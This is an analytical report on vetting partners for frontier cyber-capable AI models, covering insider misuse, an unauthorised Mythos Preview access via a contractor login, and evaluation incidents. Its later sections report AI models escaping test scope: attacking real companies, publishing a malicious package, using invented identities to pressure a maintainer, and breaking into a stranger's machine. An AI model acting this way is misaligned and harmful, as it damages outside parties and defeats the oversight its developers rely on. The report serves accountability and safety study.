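OpenAI expanded the programme on 10 August. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 firms, from consultancies such as KPMG and Accenture to security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Sophos. These firms can use Blue or Red on clients' systems, but the clients never receive the models. By December, OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* described two versions of this arrangement. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the client gets the result.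 In a product integration, the partner builds the model into its software for limited tasks. Sophos, for example, uses the models to check whether an intruder could exploit a weakness, and its analysts review the suggested fix.

Keeping the model away from clients greatly reduces the number of people who can ask it for an exploit. But it also means that OpenAI has no direct relationship with the organisation whose permission makes the work lawful. Imagine that a bank hires a consultancy to test its online services:

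| Who vouches | To whom | For what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The public, in effect | The consultancy is fit to use the model |
| The bank | The consultancy | The bank owns the listed systems, or may have them tested |
| The consultancy | OpenAI | The bank has authorised the work |
| The consultancy's tester | The model | The addresses in the prompt are those on the bank's list |

OpenAI checks the consultancy, but after that each party takes another's word for which servers may be tested. Suppose the bank's list is two years old, and the bank has since given up one server, whose address the hosting provider reassigned to a payroll company. The model would attack the payroll company even though the bank and the consultancy are both honest. A criminal could also set up a company, hire a testing firm and give it a list of a rival's servers.

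The testing firm can guard against both fairly simply by asking the client, before the test, to place a file with a random code on each server, which only someone who controls the server can do. The payroll company's machine would fail this check. A criminal who had already broken into the rival could still place the file, and the check doesn't show that a hosting provider has consented. But it would give the firm evidence of control rather than just a signature, and OpenAI could require it for any live target.

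It isn't clear that OpenAI requires this. OpenAI lists an agreed scope for each test, activity logs and human review among the safeguards that may apply, but says they vary with the job. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* interprets this to mean that no fixed set applies everywhere and that the contract determines which ones a client gets. Some flexibility is sensible, since a product that sorts security alerts doesn't need a list of servers it may attack. But a defined scope should always be required for penetration testing, because without one the testing is a crime.

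To be fair to OpenAI, good testing firms were asking clients for written permission long before these models existed. They also have their own reasons to be careful, since a firm that breaks into the wrong company may face prosecution, and its other clients will hear about it. Those incentives are probably strong at KPMG or NCC Group, but weaker at a small firm that joins later and needs the work. They also prevent mistakes only if a person has time to notice that an address looks wrong, and a model that can test hundreds of servers overnight leaves much less time for that.

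Anthropic makes firms get separate approval for each service they offer to clients, and OpenAI may do something similar in practice. Its engineers help partners build and validate each product or service, including the safeguards, before launch. That gives OpenAI a chance to see how a partner plans to confirm permission, but not whether the partner does so for every client after launch.

### Wide or narrow access

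OpenAI argues for admitting so many defenders partly on grounds of fairness. In April, the company wrote that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to avoid arbitrary choices by using clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, and to automate them over time. A small hospital could then qualify on the same terms as a bank, without knowing anyone at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this approach with that of Anthropic, which had just given Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

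There is also a practical argument for broad access. Attackers can find a weak water utility without applying for access or being well known. If the developer picks 50 defenders by hand, it will miss most of the organisations that attackers will find. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes a market splitting into two camps. One argues that only broad, verified access can stop attackers from outmatching defenders, while the other holds that such models are too dangerous for anything but invitation-only groups.

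Objective criteria are limited because the ones a computer can check mostly concern identity. OpenAI wrote in May that before widening access it needs to be more certain of who the user is, which systems are being tested and whether the user has permission to test them. A passport helps only with the first. Among thousands of members, even a good screen will probably let in a few people who misuse the models.

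How much harm those few could do depends on what access they get. They could do a great deal with GPT-5.6 Cyber, but under Blue the model still refuses nearly all the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, so OpenAI can use a rather crude screen for that tier. Identity verification backed by a hardware key seems about right.

OpenAI's principle fits Red much less well. Individuals can't apply, and GPT-6 Cyber went first to customers OpenAI selected. Applicants have to pass a suitability review whose criteria OpenAI hasn't published. If an individual fails verification for Blue, OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or explain the checks behind it. So OpenAI does decide centrally who can use the models that matter most. That is defensible for a model with OpenAI's top risk rating. But Anthropic, which started out as the more selective of the two, now publishes much more detailed conditions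 for its equivalent tier, so applicants there have a better idea of what they have to show.

Independent researchers have the strongest case that the system is too restrictive. Blue's reduced refusals cover GPT-6 Sol but not the newer GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was working to extend them to Blue users of GPT-6 Astra, but in late November it offered this only to those whose organisation already had Red approval. A freelancer who reports flaws for a living therefore falls further behind with each release, while attackers can strip the guardrails from an open-weight model. A good record under Blue provides no route to Red, so it's hard to see how the freelancer could earn more trust.

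Individuals could get around at least some of the restrictions by registering a one-person company and applying again. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that from 20 November, individuals could no longer use Blue through the API, the interface that lets their own software call the model, and had to move to a business account to keep that access. Both honest and dishonest researchers could register a company for this purpose. The KYB check would confirm that the company exists, but not that the person behind it is trustworthy.

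OpenAI also upset many of these researchers in late October, when it emailed individual members that it would train its models on their Blue sessions from 29 November, even if they had turned training off. OpenAI said this was partly to improve safeguards against cyber misuse. Until then, the login settings that OpenAI required for Daybreak had switched training off automatically. Business and enterprise customers were exempt, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (2026). After protests, OpenAI promised an opt-out, and when it launched GPT-6 Cyber it told customers they could keep opting out, as The Vanguard USA reported.

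The researchers had good reason to object. As Infobae points out, a session can contain a client's code or an unfixed flaw in someone else's product, and OpenAI hadn't said whether it would filter these out or whether people would read them. A researcher who finds a flaw in a hospital's software and promises its maker to keep quiet for 90 days would break that promise by giving the details to a third party for training. Such a researcher needs the opt-out to follow the disclosure norms that OpenAI wants its members to share.

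## Insiders at trusted security firms

Developers mostly approve organisations and let each one decide which of its staff use the model. A firm can therefore deserve approval and still employ someone who misuses the access. This problem arose on the first day of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, though Anthropic may not have known until two weeks later.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

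Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They belonged to a Discord channel for collecting information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined this person's login with information from a data breach at another company to work out where to find the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

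The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so it almost certainly had access. How it used the model is less certain, because the only account comes from Bloomberg's anonymous source. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the source said the group used Mythos regularly, but for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. The group reportedly avoided offensive work so that nobody would notice it. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. People in this position have an obvious reason to play down what they did, though requests for simple websites would also be very hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

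Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, but didn't say whether it had noticed anything before Bloomberg's report. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published. This suggests that neither Anthropic nor the contractor had detected the group in two weeks, although companies sometimes leave an intruder's access open while they investigate. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any findings since, so outsiders can't tell whether the contractor's employee knowingly lent the login, how many people used it, or whether the claim about other models was true.

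Vetting the contractor would probably have shown a real company doing real evaluation work. A background check on the employee might not have helped either, since such checks look for things like convictions and debts, and chatting online about unreleased AI models isn't a crime. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak was "bound to happen". Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model. That doesn't follow, because the group had an insider's login, and its success is little evidence that a foreign state had one too.

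Better login controls might have helped. The group had to work out where the model was, which suggests that the employee's job didn't involve Mythos. If so, Anthropic or the contractor could have stopped the group by limiting each login to the models its owner was working on. A hardware key, which OpenAI requires for individual members of Daybreak Blue, would have made the login harder to share, though the employee could still have typed in friends' requests. Anthropic has since asked firms applying for Red Team Access through its Cyber Verification Program to use company-controlled devices and limit outbound connections, but it hasn't published what it asks of its own contractors.

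### Peter Williams and the exploits stolen from Trenchant

Peter Williams wanted money, whereas the group on Discord may have only wanted to try a secret model. He worked for L3Harris Trenchant, a firm that would have looked excellent to almost any vetting team. Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, finds software flaws and builds exploits that it sells only to the US government and selected allies. It keeps its sensitive code on a network with no connection to the internet. In the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, an FBI official called it a "cleared defense contractor", a term that normally means the government has approved a company to handle classified work.

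Williams had a strong record too. He worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Lawfare. For part of that time he helped vet security products for use on classified networks, according to *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, published by the security news site Zero Day. In 2016 he joined one of the two firms that later became Trenchant. The Justice Department's announcements don't list the checks he had passed, but intelligence agencies screen their staff closely, so he had probably been through more vetting than most users of any AI access programme.

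In April 2022, Williams contacted Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys exploits and advertises the Russian government among its customers. He used the name John Taylor and agreed to sell the first tool for $240,000. Over the next three years he stole eight exploit components and signed a separate contract for each. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million, according to *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia). He also agreed to provide support after the sale, for example by updating an exploit if a software maker's patch stopped it working.

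Trenchant learned from the FBI in October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, that a foreign broker had some of its tools. In the same month it made Williams general manager. It opened an internal inquiry and had him oversee the investigator. The inquiry found that a former employee had improperly connected to the internet but found no other compromise of the secure network, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025).

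In February 2025, Williams told a Trenchant developer over a video call that he was suspended. The company later fired the developer. Colleagues told him that Trenchant suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He denied it, saying he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to those for Chrome. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for Williams's own actions.

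In June 2025 Williams agreed to sell an eighth tool for $500,000, and he delivered it days before the FBI interviewed him on 2 July. In the interview he described the easiest way for an insider to have taken the code, and he later admitted that he had used this method. He confessed on 6 August, after agents showed him receipts for his cryptocurrency payments, copies of his contracts and evidence of his anonymous email accounts.

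On 24 February 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The court also ordered him to give up $1.3 million, a house, watches and jewellery, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors had asked for nine years in prison and $35 million in restitution, Williams's own estimate of what two of the tools were worth, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. The court later set restitution to Trenchant and L3Harris at $10 million, on top of the $1.3 million, Zero Day reports.

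Prosecutors accused neither company of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*. A developer that vetted Trenchant in 2024 would have found a respected firm with strict rules about its customers and an isolated network. It would also have been relying on Williams, the general manager, because he or somebody who reported to him would normally attest that the firm guarded its logins and checked its staff. OpenAI's terms require a customer to report suspected misuse by its own employees, but Williams would have had a say in whether Trenchant reported suspicions about him.

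A better check on Williams himself probably would not have exposed him. His lawyer blamed severe stress and exhaustion, and relatives described financial pressure. Prosecutors blamed greed, noting that he had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same period. On either account, he changed years after he was hired. Regular financial checks would have had a better chance of exposing him, since he spent about $1.3 million on holidays, cars, jewellery and a deposit on a house, but he could have explained much of that spending by his income, which was $775,000 in 2024.

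The case is also a problem for Hardin's idea that trust can rest on interest. Williams's job paid him more than the Russian broker did, and he would lose it if he was caught, so a developer that asked what he stood to lose would have judged him a safe choice. He presumably thought he wouldn't be caught, and he had unusually good reason to, because his "super user" access to the secure network let him see all its activity and logs.

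Controls on that access could have helped most. Trenchant could have required a second person's approval before anyone copied code off the network. It could have kept a copy of the logs where the managers whose activity they recorded couldn't see them, and L3Harris could have run the inquiry from outside the subsidiary. None of these measures would have required anyone to judge Williams's character. An AI developer has the advantage that it can keep its own logs out of reach of a partner's managers. But an employee could still carry a saved exploit out of the partner's network the way Williams did.

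Williams's lawyer argued that he had sold only the tools he thought least likely to cause harm. But Williams could not control whether they caused harm once he had sold them. He recognised that a South Korean broker had code he had sold, and still sold at least one more tool afterwards. The US Treasury says Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*.

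AI could make this kind of sale more tempting. Williams could steal only what specialists at Trenchant had already built, but an employee with a cyber-capable model could have it build new exploits. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to make Linux exploits for about $1,270 each. Most of those would probably sell to a broker for far less than $240,000, but an employee wouldn't need to sell many to make a large profit.

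### The incident responders who joined a ransomware gang

While Williams sold his employer's products, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin attacked the kind of companies their employers were paid to help. Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia, which helps companies deal with break-ins. Martin was a ransomware negotiator at DigitalMint, where he bargained on behalf of victims with the criminals who had locked their files. A third man, Angelo Martino, had the same job there.

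Between April and December 2023, the three used ransomware called ALPHV BlackCat against companies across the United States. The gang behind it rented out its software and extortion website for 20% of any ransom, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. CyberScoop's *Former incident responders sentenced to 4 years in prison* lists five victims: a medical company, a pharmaceutical company, a doctor's office, an engineering company and a drone maker. Only the medical company paid, sending about $1.2 million in Bitcoin. After the gang took its share, the three men split about $960,000, or $320,000 each. The attackers also caused the leak of patient data from the doctor's office.

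The Justice Department hasn't explained in its announcements how the FBI first suspected them. The bureau seized several of BlackCat's websites in December 2023, which may have given it leads. Agents interviewed Goldberg in June 2025, and ten days later he and his wife flew to Paris on one-way tickets. The FBI tracked him through ten countries, and he was arrested in September when he landed in Mexico City. Police arrested Martin in October. Both pleaded guilty in December to conspiring to extort, and on 30 April 2026 each was sentenced to four years in prison.

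Martino did much more damage without hacking anybody. Starting in April 2023, he sold BlackCat's attackers the negotiating positions of five DigitalMint clients, including their insurance limits, so the attackers knew how much to demand. CyberScoop puts the ransoms he helped extort at $75.3 million. In July 2026 he was sentenced to 70 months in prison, and by then the authorities had seized $10 million of his assets, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

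Prosecutors haven't accused Sygnia or DigitalMint of knowing about any of this. Both firms say they fired the men after hearing from federal authorities. If Sygnia first heard around the time of the FBI interview, Goldberg could have kept his job for about a year and a half after his own attacks ended.

Neither firm's pre-employment checks are public, so it's impossible to say whether they were careless. Both firms did real business, and a developer that vetted either one would have found clients, contracts and trained staff. The announcements mention no earlier convictions for Goldberg or Martin, so a criminal records check might well have found nothing. The Justice Department says DigitalMint hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun, so he may already have been part of it when he applied. If he was, a records check would not have shown it, because he had not been caught.

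Controls on the firms' own software might not have stopped the attacks either, since the men rented their ransomware from a gang. Controls on an AI model might not have stopped them either if the men had chosen not to use their employers' access. If they had tried to use it, the access tier would have mattered a great deal. Incident response falls under Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, where the safeguards stopped nearly all the multi-stage attacks in Anthropic's test. These limits protect against a dishonest employee as well as they do against a dishonest firm, because they don't depend on anyone's honesty.

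Martino's own scheme would have been easier to disrupt. DigitalMint could have withheld clients' insurance limits from the negotiator, or had a second negotiator review each case. It could also have compared the ransoms that different negotiators' clients paid. A pattern might have been hard to see with only five clients affected, but a run of demands close to the policy limit would have been a good reason to look more closely.

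A second reviewer doesn't help if the reviewer is an accomplice, and Martin and Martino were colleagues. Suppose a firm has 20 testers, two of whom are working together, and requires a second tester to approve every exploit that leaves its network. If testers choose their own approvers, these two can approve each other's requests. If the firm picks the approver at random from the other 19, each request from a dishonest tester has about a 5% chance of going to the accomplice. Otherwise, an honest colleague sees the request and may report it. Small firms can't do this, and a firm with two testers would need an outside approver.

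### The dispute at Huntress

Courts established what Williams, Goldberg and Martin did, but a 2026 dispute at Huntress, an American security company, remains unresolved. The two sides in that dispute disagree mainly about what to call the conduct.

Ben Folland, a former Huntress analyst, alleged that a current employee had told a ransomware operator known as Devman about law enforcement's interest in him. Folland says the employee passed on screenshots showing agents' names, and he considers this an insider threat, according to SC Media's *Huntress CEO addresses insider threat claims amid employee-cybercriminal communication* (2026). In Huntress' *These Recent Insider Threat Allegations*, its chief executive, Kyle Hanslovan, acknowledged that the employee had told a criminal that law enforcement had been in touch about him, and called this "poor judgment". But he said the company had found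 no illegal conduct, insider threat or exposure of customers' data, and that law enforcement had reached the same conclusion. He added that Folland had also had questionable long-term contact with criminals. Huntress had tightened its rules for researchers and was still investigating.

Huntress lets its researchers talk to criminals when this helps an investigation, so contact alone doesn't prove misconduct. A developer vetting Huntress could have asked about its policy on such contact and would probably have got a reasonable answer, but it would have learned more by asking who reads the conversations. If a second person had been able to see the channel, the employee might have reconsidered, and the company would have had a fuller record for settling the dispute. According to Huntress, Folland was the first to report the concern. Firms that want to hear about misconduct therefore depend on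 colleagues who are willing to speak up, and a developer could reasonably ask a partner how it treats employees who do.

### Why these cases give no rate of betrayal

These cases don't show whether betrayal at security firms is common or rare. CyberScoop describes the ransomware case as rare, which is plausible, but the public knows only about the people who were caught. Calculating a rate would require counting the offenders who weren't caught and the honest employees who had the same opportunities, and nobody has counted either group.

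Offenders who get caught may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 50 insiders are selling exploits. Ten are reckless, with a 50% chance of getting caught, and 40 are careful, with a 5% chance. On average, the authorities will catch five reckless sellers and two careful ones, so about 71% of known offenders will be reckless, compared with 20% of all offenders. Williams bought a $1.5 million house days before he met the FBI. A developer that learned from his case to watch for sudden wealth might catch another seller who spends conspicuously but miss four who leave the money in a foreign account.

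The way these cases came to light is also a poor guide to how often firms catch their own insiders. An anonymous source exposed the use of Mythos, and federal agents found Williams, Goldberg and Martin. A company that catches an employee early can dismiss him quietly, and has good commercial reasons to do so. Those successes seldom reach a court or a newspaper, so the public record makes internal controls look worse than they are. It also leaves out any thefts that nobody discovered, which makes the controls look better. These cases don't show which effect is larger.

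These cases still show what can happen. The Williams case alone is enough to show that long service in intelligence and a very senior job don't rule out betrayal. The earlier calculation of how many willing misusers would pass a screen used an invented rate, and these cases don't provide a real one.

### Vetting the firm and vetting its people

The access programmes leave most of the vetting of individuals to their employers, with good reason. An employer knows its staff far better than a developer does, and in many countries employment and privacy law limits what an outside company may ask about them. Checking tens of thousands of people would also take a long time, and attackers would continue working in the meantime. But the arrangement works badly when the dishonest person is in charge, as at Trenchant, or when the employer doesn't know that anything is wrong, as Sygnia and DigitalMint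 say happened to them.

A developer could close some of the gap without vetting everyone itself. It could ask for the names of users in the tiers that permit offensive work, which wouldn't be hard for Anthropic, since it already caps the number of users in those tiers. It could require the partner to name two people who can report misuse, one of them outside the team that uses the model and senior enough to report on the general manager. Partners could also repeat their background checks every year or two, which might reveal debts or a conviction that came after hiring. But Williams would probably have passed these repeated checks, so they can't replace limits on what each login can do.

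With names, a developer could also notice when someone removed by one partner for misuse turned up at another. At present, a firm that quietly dismisses an employee may have no reason to tell anyone, and the next employer may be an approved partner too. Several developers could share a list of people removed for misuse, which would make it more useful but also considerably more dangerous to anyone on it by mistake. The employee whom Trenchant fired would probably have been on that list, and Williams, who oversaw the inquiry, would not. A shared list should therefore record the evidence for each entry, and people should be able to see their own entry and appeal it to someone other than their former boss.

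## Testing partners whose mistakes reached real systems

Williams and the incident responders broke the rules on purpose, but partners can also cause attacks by mistake. In 2026, AI models attacked strangers' computers during tests run by evaluators, organisations that assess how dangerous a model is. These evaluators appeared to share the developers' aims. Developers let them run models without the filters that normally block hacking, because they need to see each model at its most capable.

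A common test is the capture-the-flag challenge. The evaluator builds a simulated network, hides secret information in it, and has the model break in and retrieve it. This is safe only if the model attacks nothing outside the simulation.

### Four break-ins during Irregular's tests

Irregular is an Israeli company that builds cybersecurity tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations during Irregular's tests.

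Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the open internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and wrote that neither company had known about the connection. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

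The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so they went unnoticed for up to about three months. Anthropic began its search on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had found all three by Friday. It told Irregular and contacted the three organisations on Monday. By the time it published, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally broken its target, which made the task impossible. After trying and failing eight times to end the task, it broke into a stranger's machine, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing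 else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing good evidence that the internet was real, and had acted recklessly. It admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. The new explanation puts more of the responsibility on Anthropic, because Irregular built the tests but didn't train the models.

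### What Anthropic and Irregular each accepted

Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Its prompts had contained a false statement about the internet and set no limits on where the models could look. It also thought that both companies could have tested the connections beforehand, watched the runs live and read the transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its big security drive that spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

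In August, Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, blamed "human oversight" for the clash of names. The company normally checks that a fictional name isn't in use, but it missed a little-known website. It described the tests as complex and usually completed within 48 to 72 hours. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations went wrong, generally after hundreds of steps. The logs were hard to search because they are full of attacks even when a simulation works properly. Irregular also wrote that it had made sure the affected parties were notified.

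This account leaves a lot unexplained. Irregular traced the public disclosures to a single test scenario, but Anthropic had described a different scenario for each of its incidents. Irregular may have meant only that OpenAI and Meta, which also disclosed break-ins during Irregular's tests, had used the same scenario as Anthropic's first incident. In that case, its explanation doesn't cover the software package or the research model's attack. Irregular also didn't say how many incidents there were in total. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular didn't answer The Record's questions.

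Some of this caution is reasonable. Irregular had to keep customers' information confidential, and a lawyer told SC Media that a victim's complaint could lead to a criminal investigation of the AI companies. But giving the number of incidents would not have exposed any victim. Honest reporting of mishaps is one of the norms developers want partners to share, so Irregular's reticence is evidence about its values as well as its competence. The evidence is weak, because an honest company worried about lawsuits might have written much the same.

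Anthropic paused outside partners' cyber tests of its unreleased models and had resumed them by 31 August under new rules. By default, a test environment must have no internet access, and the partner should verify this before every evaluation. The partner should also confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and have a monitor end any run that goes out of bounds. Anthropic was drawing up similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, who are defenders rather than evaluators. Irregular promised to recheck company names before each run and to have people read more of the logs.

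### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July, but it had deliberately connected its test machines to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. The models had internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. As a trusted partner, AISI could also switch off the developers' misuse filters.

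In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. Human reviewers caught and rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that several cases had come close to causing it.

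| | Irregular's tests of Claude | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | On by mistake | On deliberately |
| What the prompt said about it | The model had none | Nothing about what the model must not do there |
| Break-ins to real systems | In all four incidents | None confirmed |
| Time before anyone noticed | Up to about seven months | About three days |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | AISI's security team, from unusual network traffic |
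| Who told those affected | Anthropic | AISI, partly through the code-hosting site GitHub |

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It took responsibility for leaving internet access open and for having no monitoring designed to watch the test live. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Some of its instructions also mistakenly put the only intended route to the solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But AISI didn't think the faulty instructions fully explained the behaviour, because the model also went out of bounds in some runs with correct ones.

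Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the conduct as a failing of the company's model. Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. That may be true of the monitors it built in August, but nothing had flagged the break-ins during Irregular's tests.

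Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July because its models might have reached the internet, and by the next day it knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. AISI's problems with the same model began on 25 July. Neither organisation said in its first report whether Anthropic had warned AISI. A warning might not have changed anything, because AISI had chosen to leave internet access on and OpenAI's incident was already public. Even so, a developer that stops its own tests of a model for safety reasons should on the same day tell every partner running that model without safeguards.

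AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

### Whether competence is easier to check than values

Some kinds of competence are much easier to check than values. An inspector can try to load an outside web page from a test machine and learn within seconds whether it can reach the internet. A partner that shares the developer's aims has no reason to fake the result. No comparable test shows whether a company would sell a software flaw if nobody were watching.

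A partner's clean record can mislead an inspector, though. Suppose a faulty set-up causes an attack on a real system in 1 run in 10,000. An inspector who watched 1,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of seeing no attacks, and would need to watch about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An inspector who tried the connection instead would find the fault on the first attempt.

Reputation would have been just as misleading. Irregular's customers included three of the leading AI companies. AISI's staff of about 100 included people from British intelligence agencies, and they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. But these facts mostly show skill at finding weaknesses, which is different from skill at keeping a model contained. AISI also had good advice. Its *International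 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced guidance from an international network of government institutes on 23 July, two days before AISI's own test went wrong. AISI was already using finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

A passing result also goes out of date as models become more capable. A partner that could safely contain last year's model may not be able to contain this year's, even if its staff and procedures are as good as before. AISI's set-up had been tolerable with weaker models, and OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability.

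Separate inspections of Anthropic and Irregular might also have found nothing wrong, because the mistake concerned what the two companies had agreed. Anthropic's prompt would have been accurate in a sealed environment, and Irregular considers controlled internet access necessary for some realistic tests. The fault was in using that prompt in an environment with internet access. Someone needed to test the prompt and environment together just before the run, without assuming that either company had understood the other.

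So a developer can check a partner's work on a particular job more easily than its values, but it can't check once and then rely on the partner's general competence. It can also make safety depend less on that competence. When AISI (2026) returned to its incident in October, it wrote that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. A sealed network helps protect outsiders from the evaluator's carelessness as well as the model's actions.

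### Who checks the evaluators

An evaluator's mistakes can also make the evidence a developer uses to decide whether a model is safe to release unreliable. When Opus 4.6 broke its own target, it could no longer complete the task as intended. If Irregular had scored that run as a failure without reading the transcript, the model would have looked less capable than it was. AISI's wrong instructions could have had the same effect. A developer might then release a model with weaker safeguards than the model needed.

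Evaluators' commercial ties are another reason to check them. Irregular calls the AI companies its customers, so it has some of the same incentive to please them that Gujarat's auditors had to please the plants that paid them. Developers also have few other evaluators to choose from. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026), citing CNBC, names only Irregular, METR and Apollo Research as examples of the few organisations able to do advanced cyber testing of AI models. This scarcity may give an evaluator the confidence to report bad news, but it also makes a careless one hard to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were still working with Irregular while they investigated.

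In October, Anthropic set four conditions for outside evaluators: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported. Independence means having no shares in the developer and not depending on it for money or operations, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A company that gets most of its income from a few AI developers would have trouble meeting that condition. Irregular did not discuss its independence in its August account.

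AISI doesn't need the developers' money, since the British government has backed it with £360 million. But it gets their models through voluntary agreements, which a developer could decline to renew. It has still published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. In October, AISI and Anthropic agreed that newer Claude models misbehaved less than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggested that better training might be part of the reason, while AISI said it couldn't rule out that the models had recognised a test. This is decent evidence of AISI's independence, although AISI was also investigating its own mistake.

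Anthropic and OpenAI both turned to METR, a nonprofit, for an outside review. METR has criticised Anthropic before, writing in May that one of the company's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It also spent six unpaid days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

METR's freedom to publish has varied, however. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it redacted nothing. Under terms announced in October, six METR employees have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.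 CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that experts still worried about independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. METR had proposed the day before that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access. Those are good rules for reviewers who already have access, but developers would still choose the reviewers.

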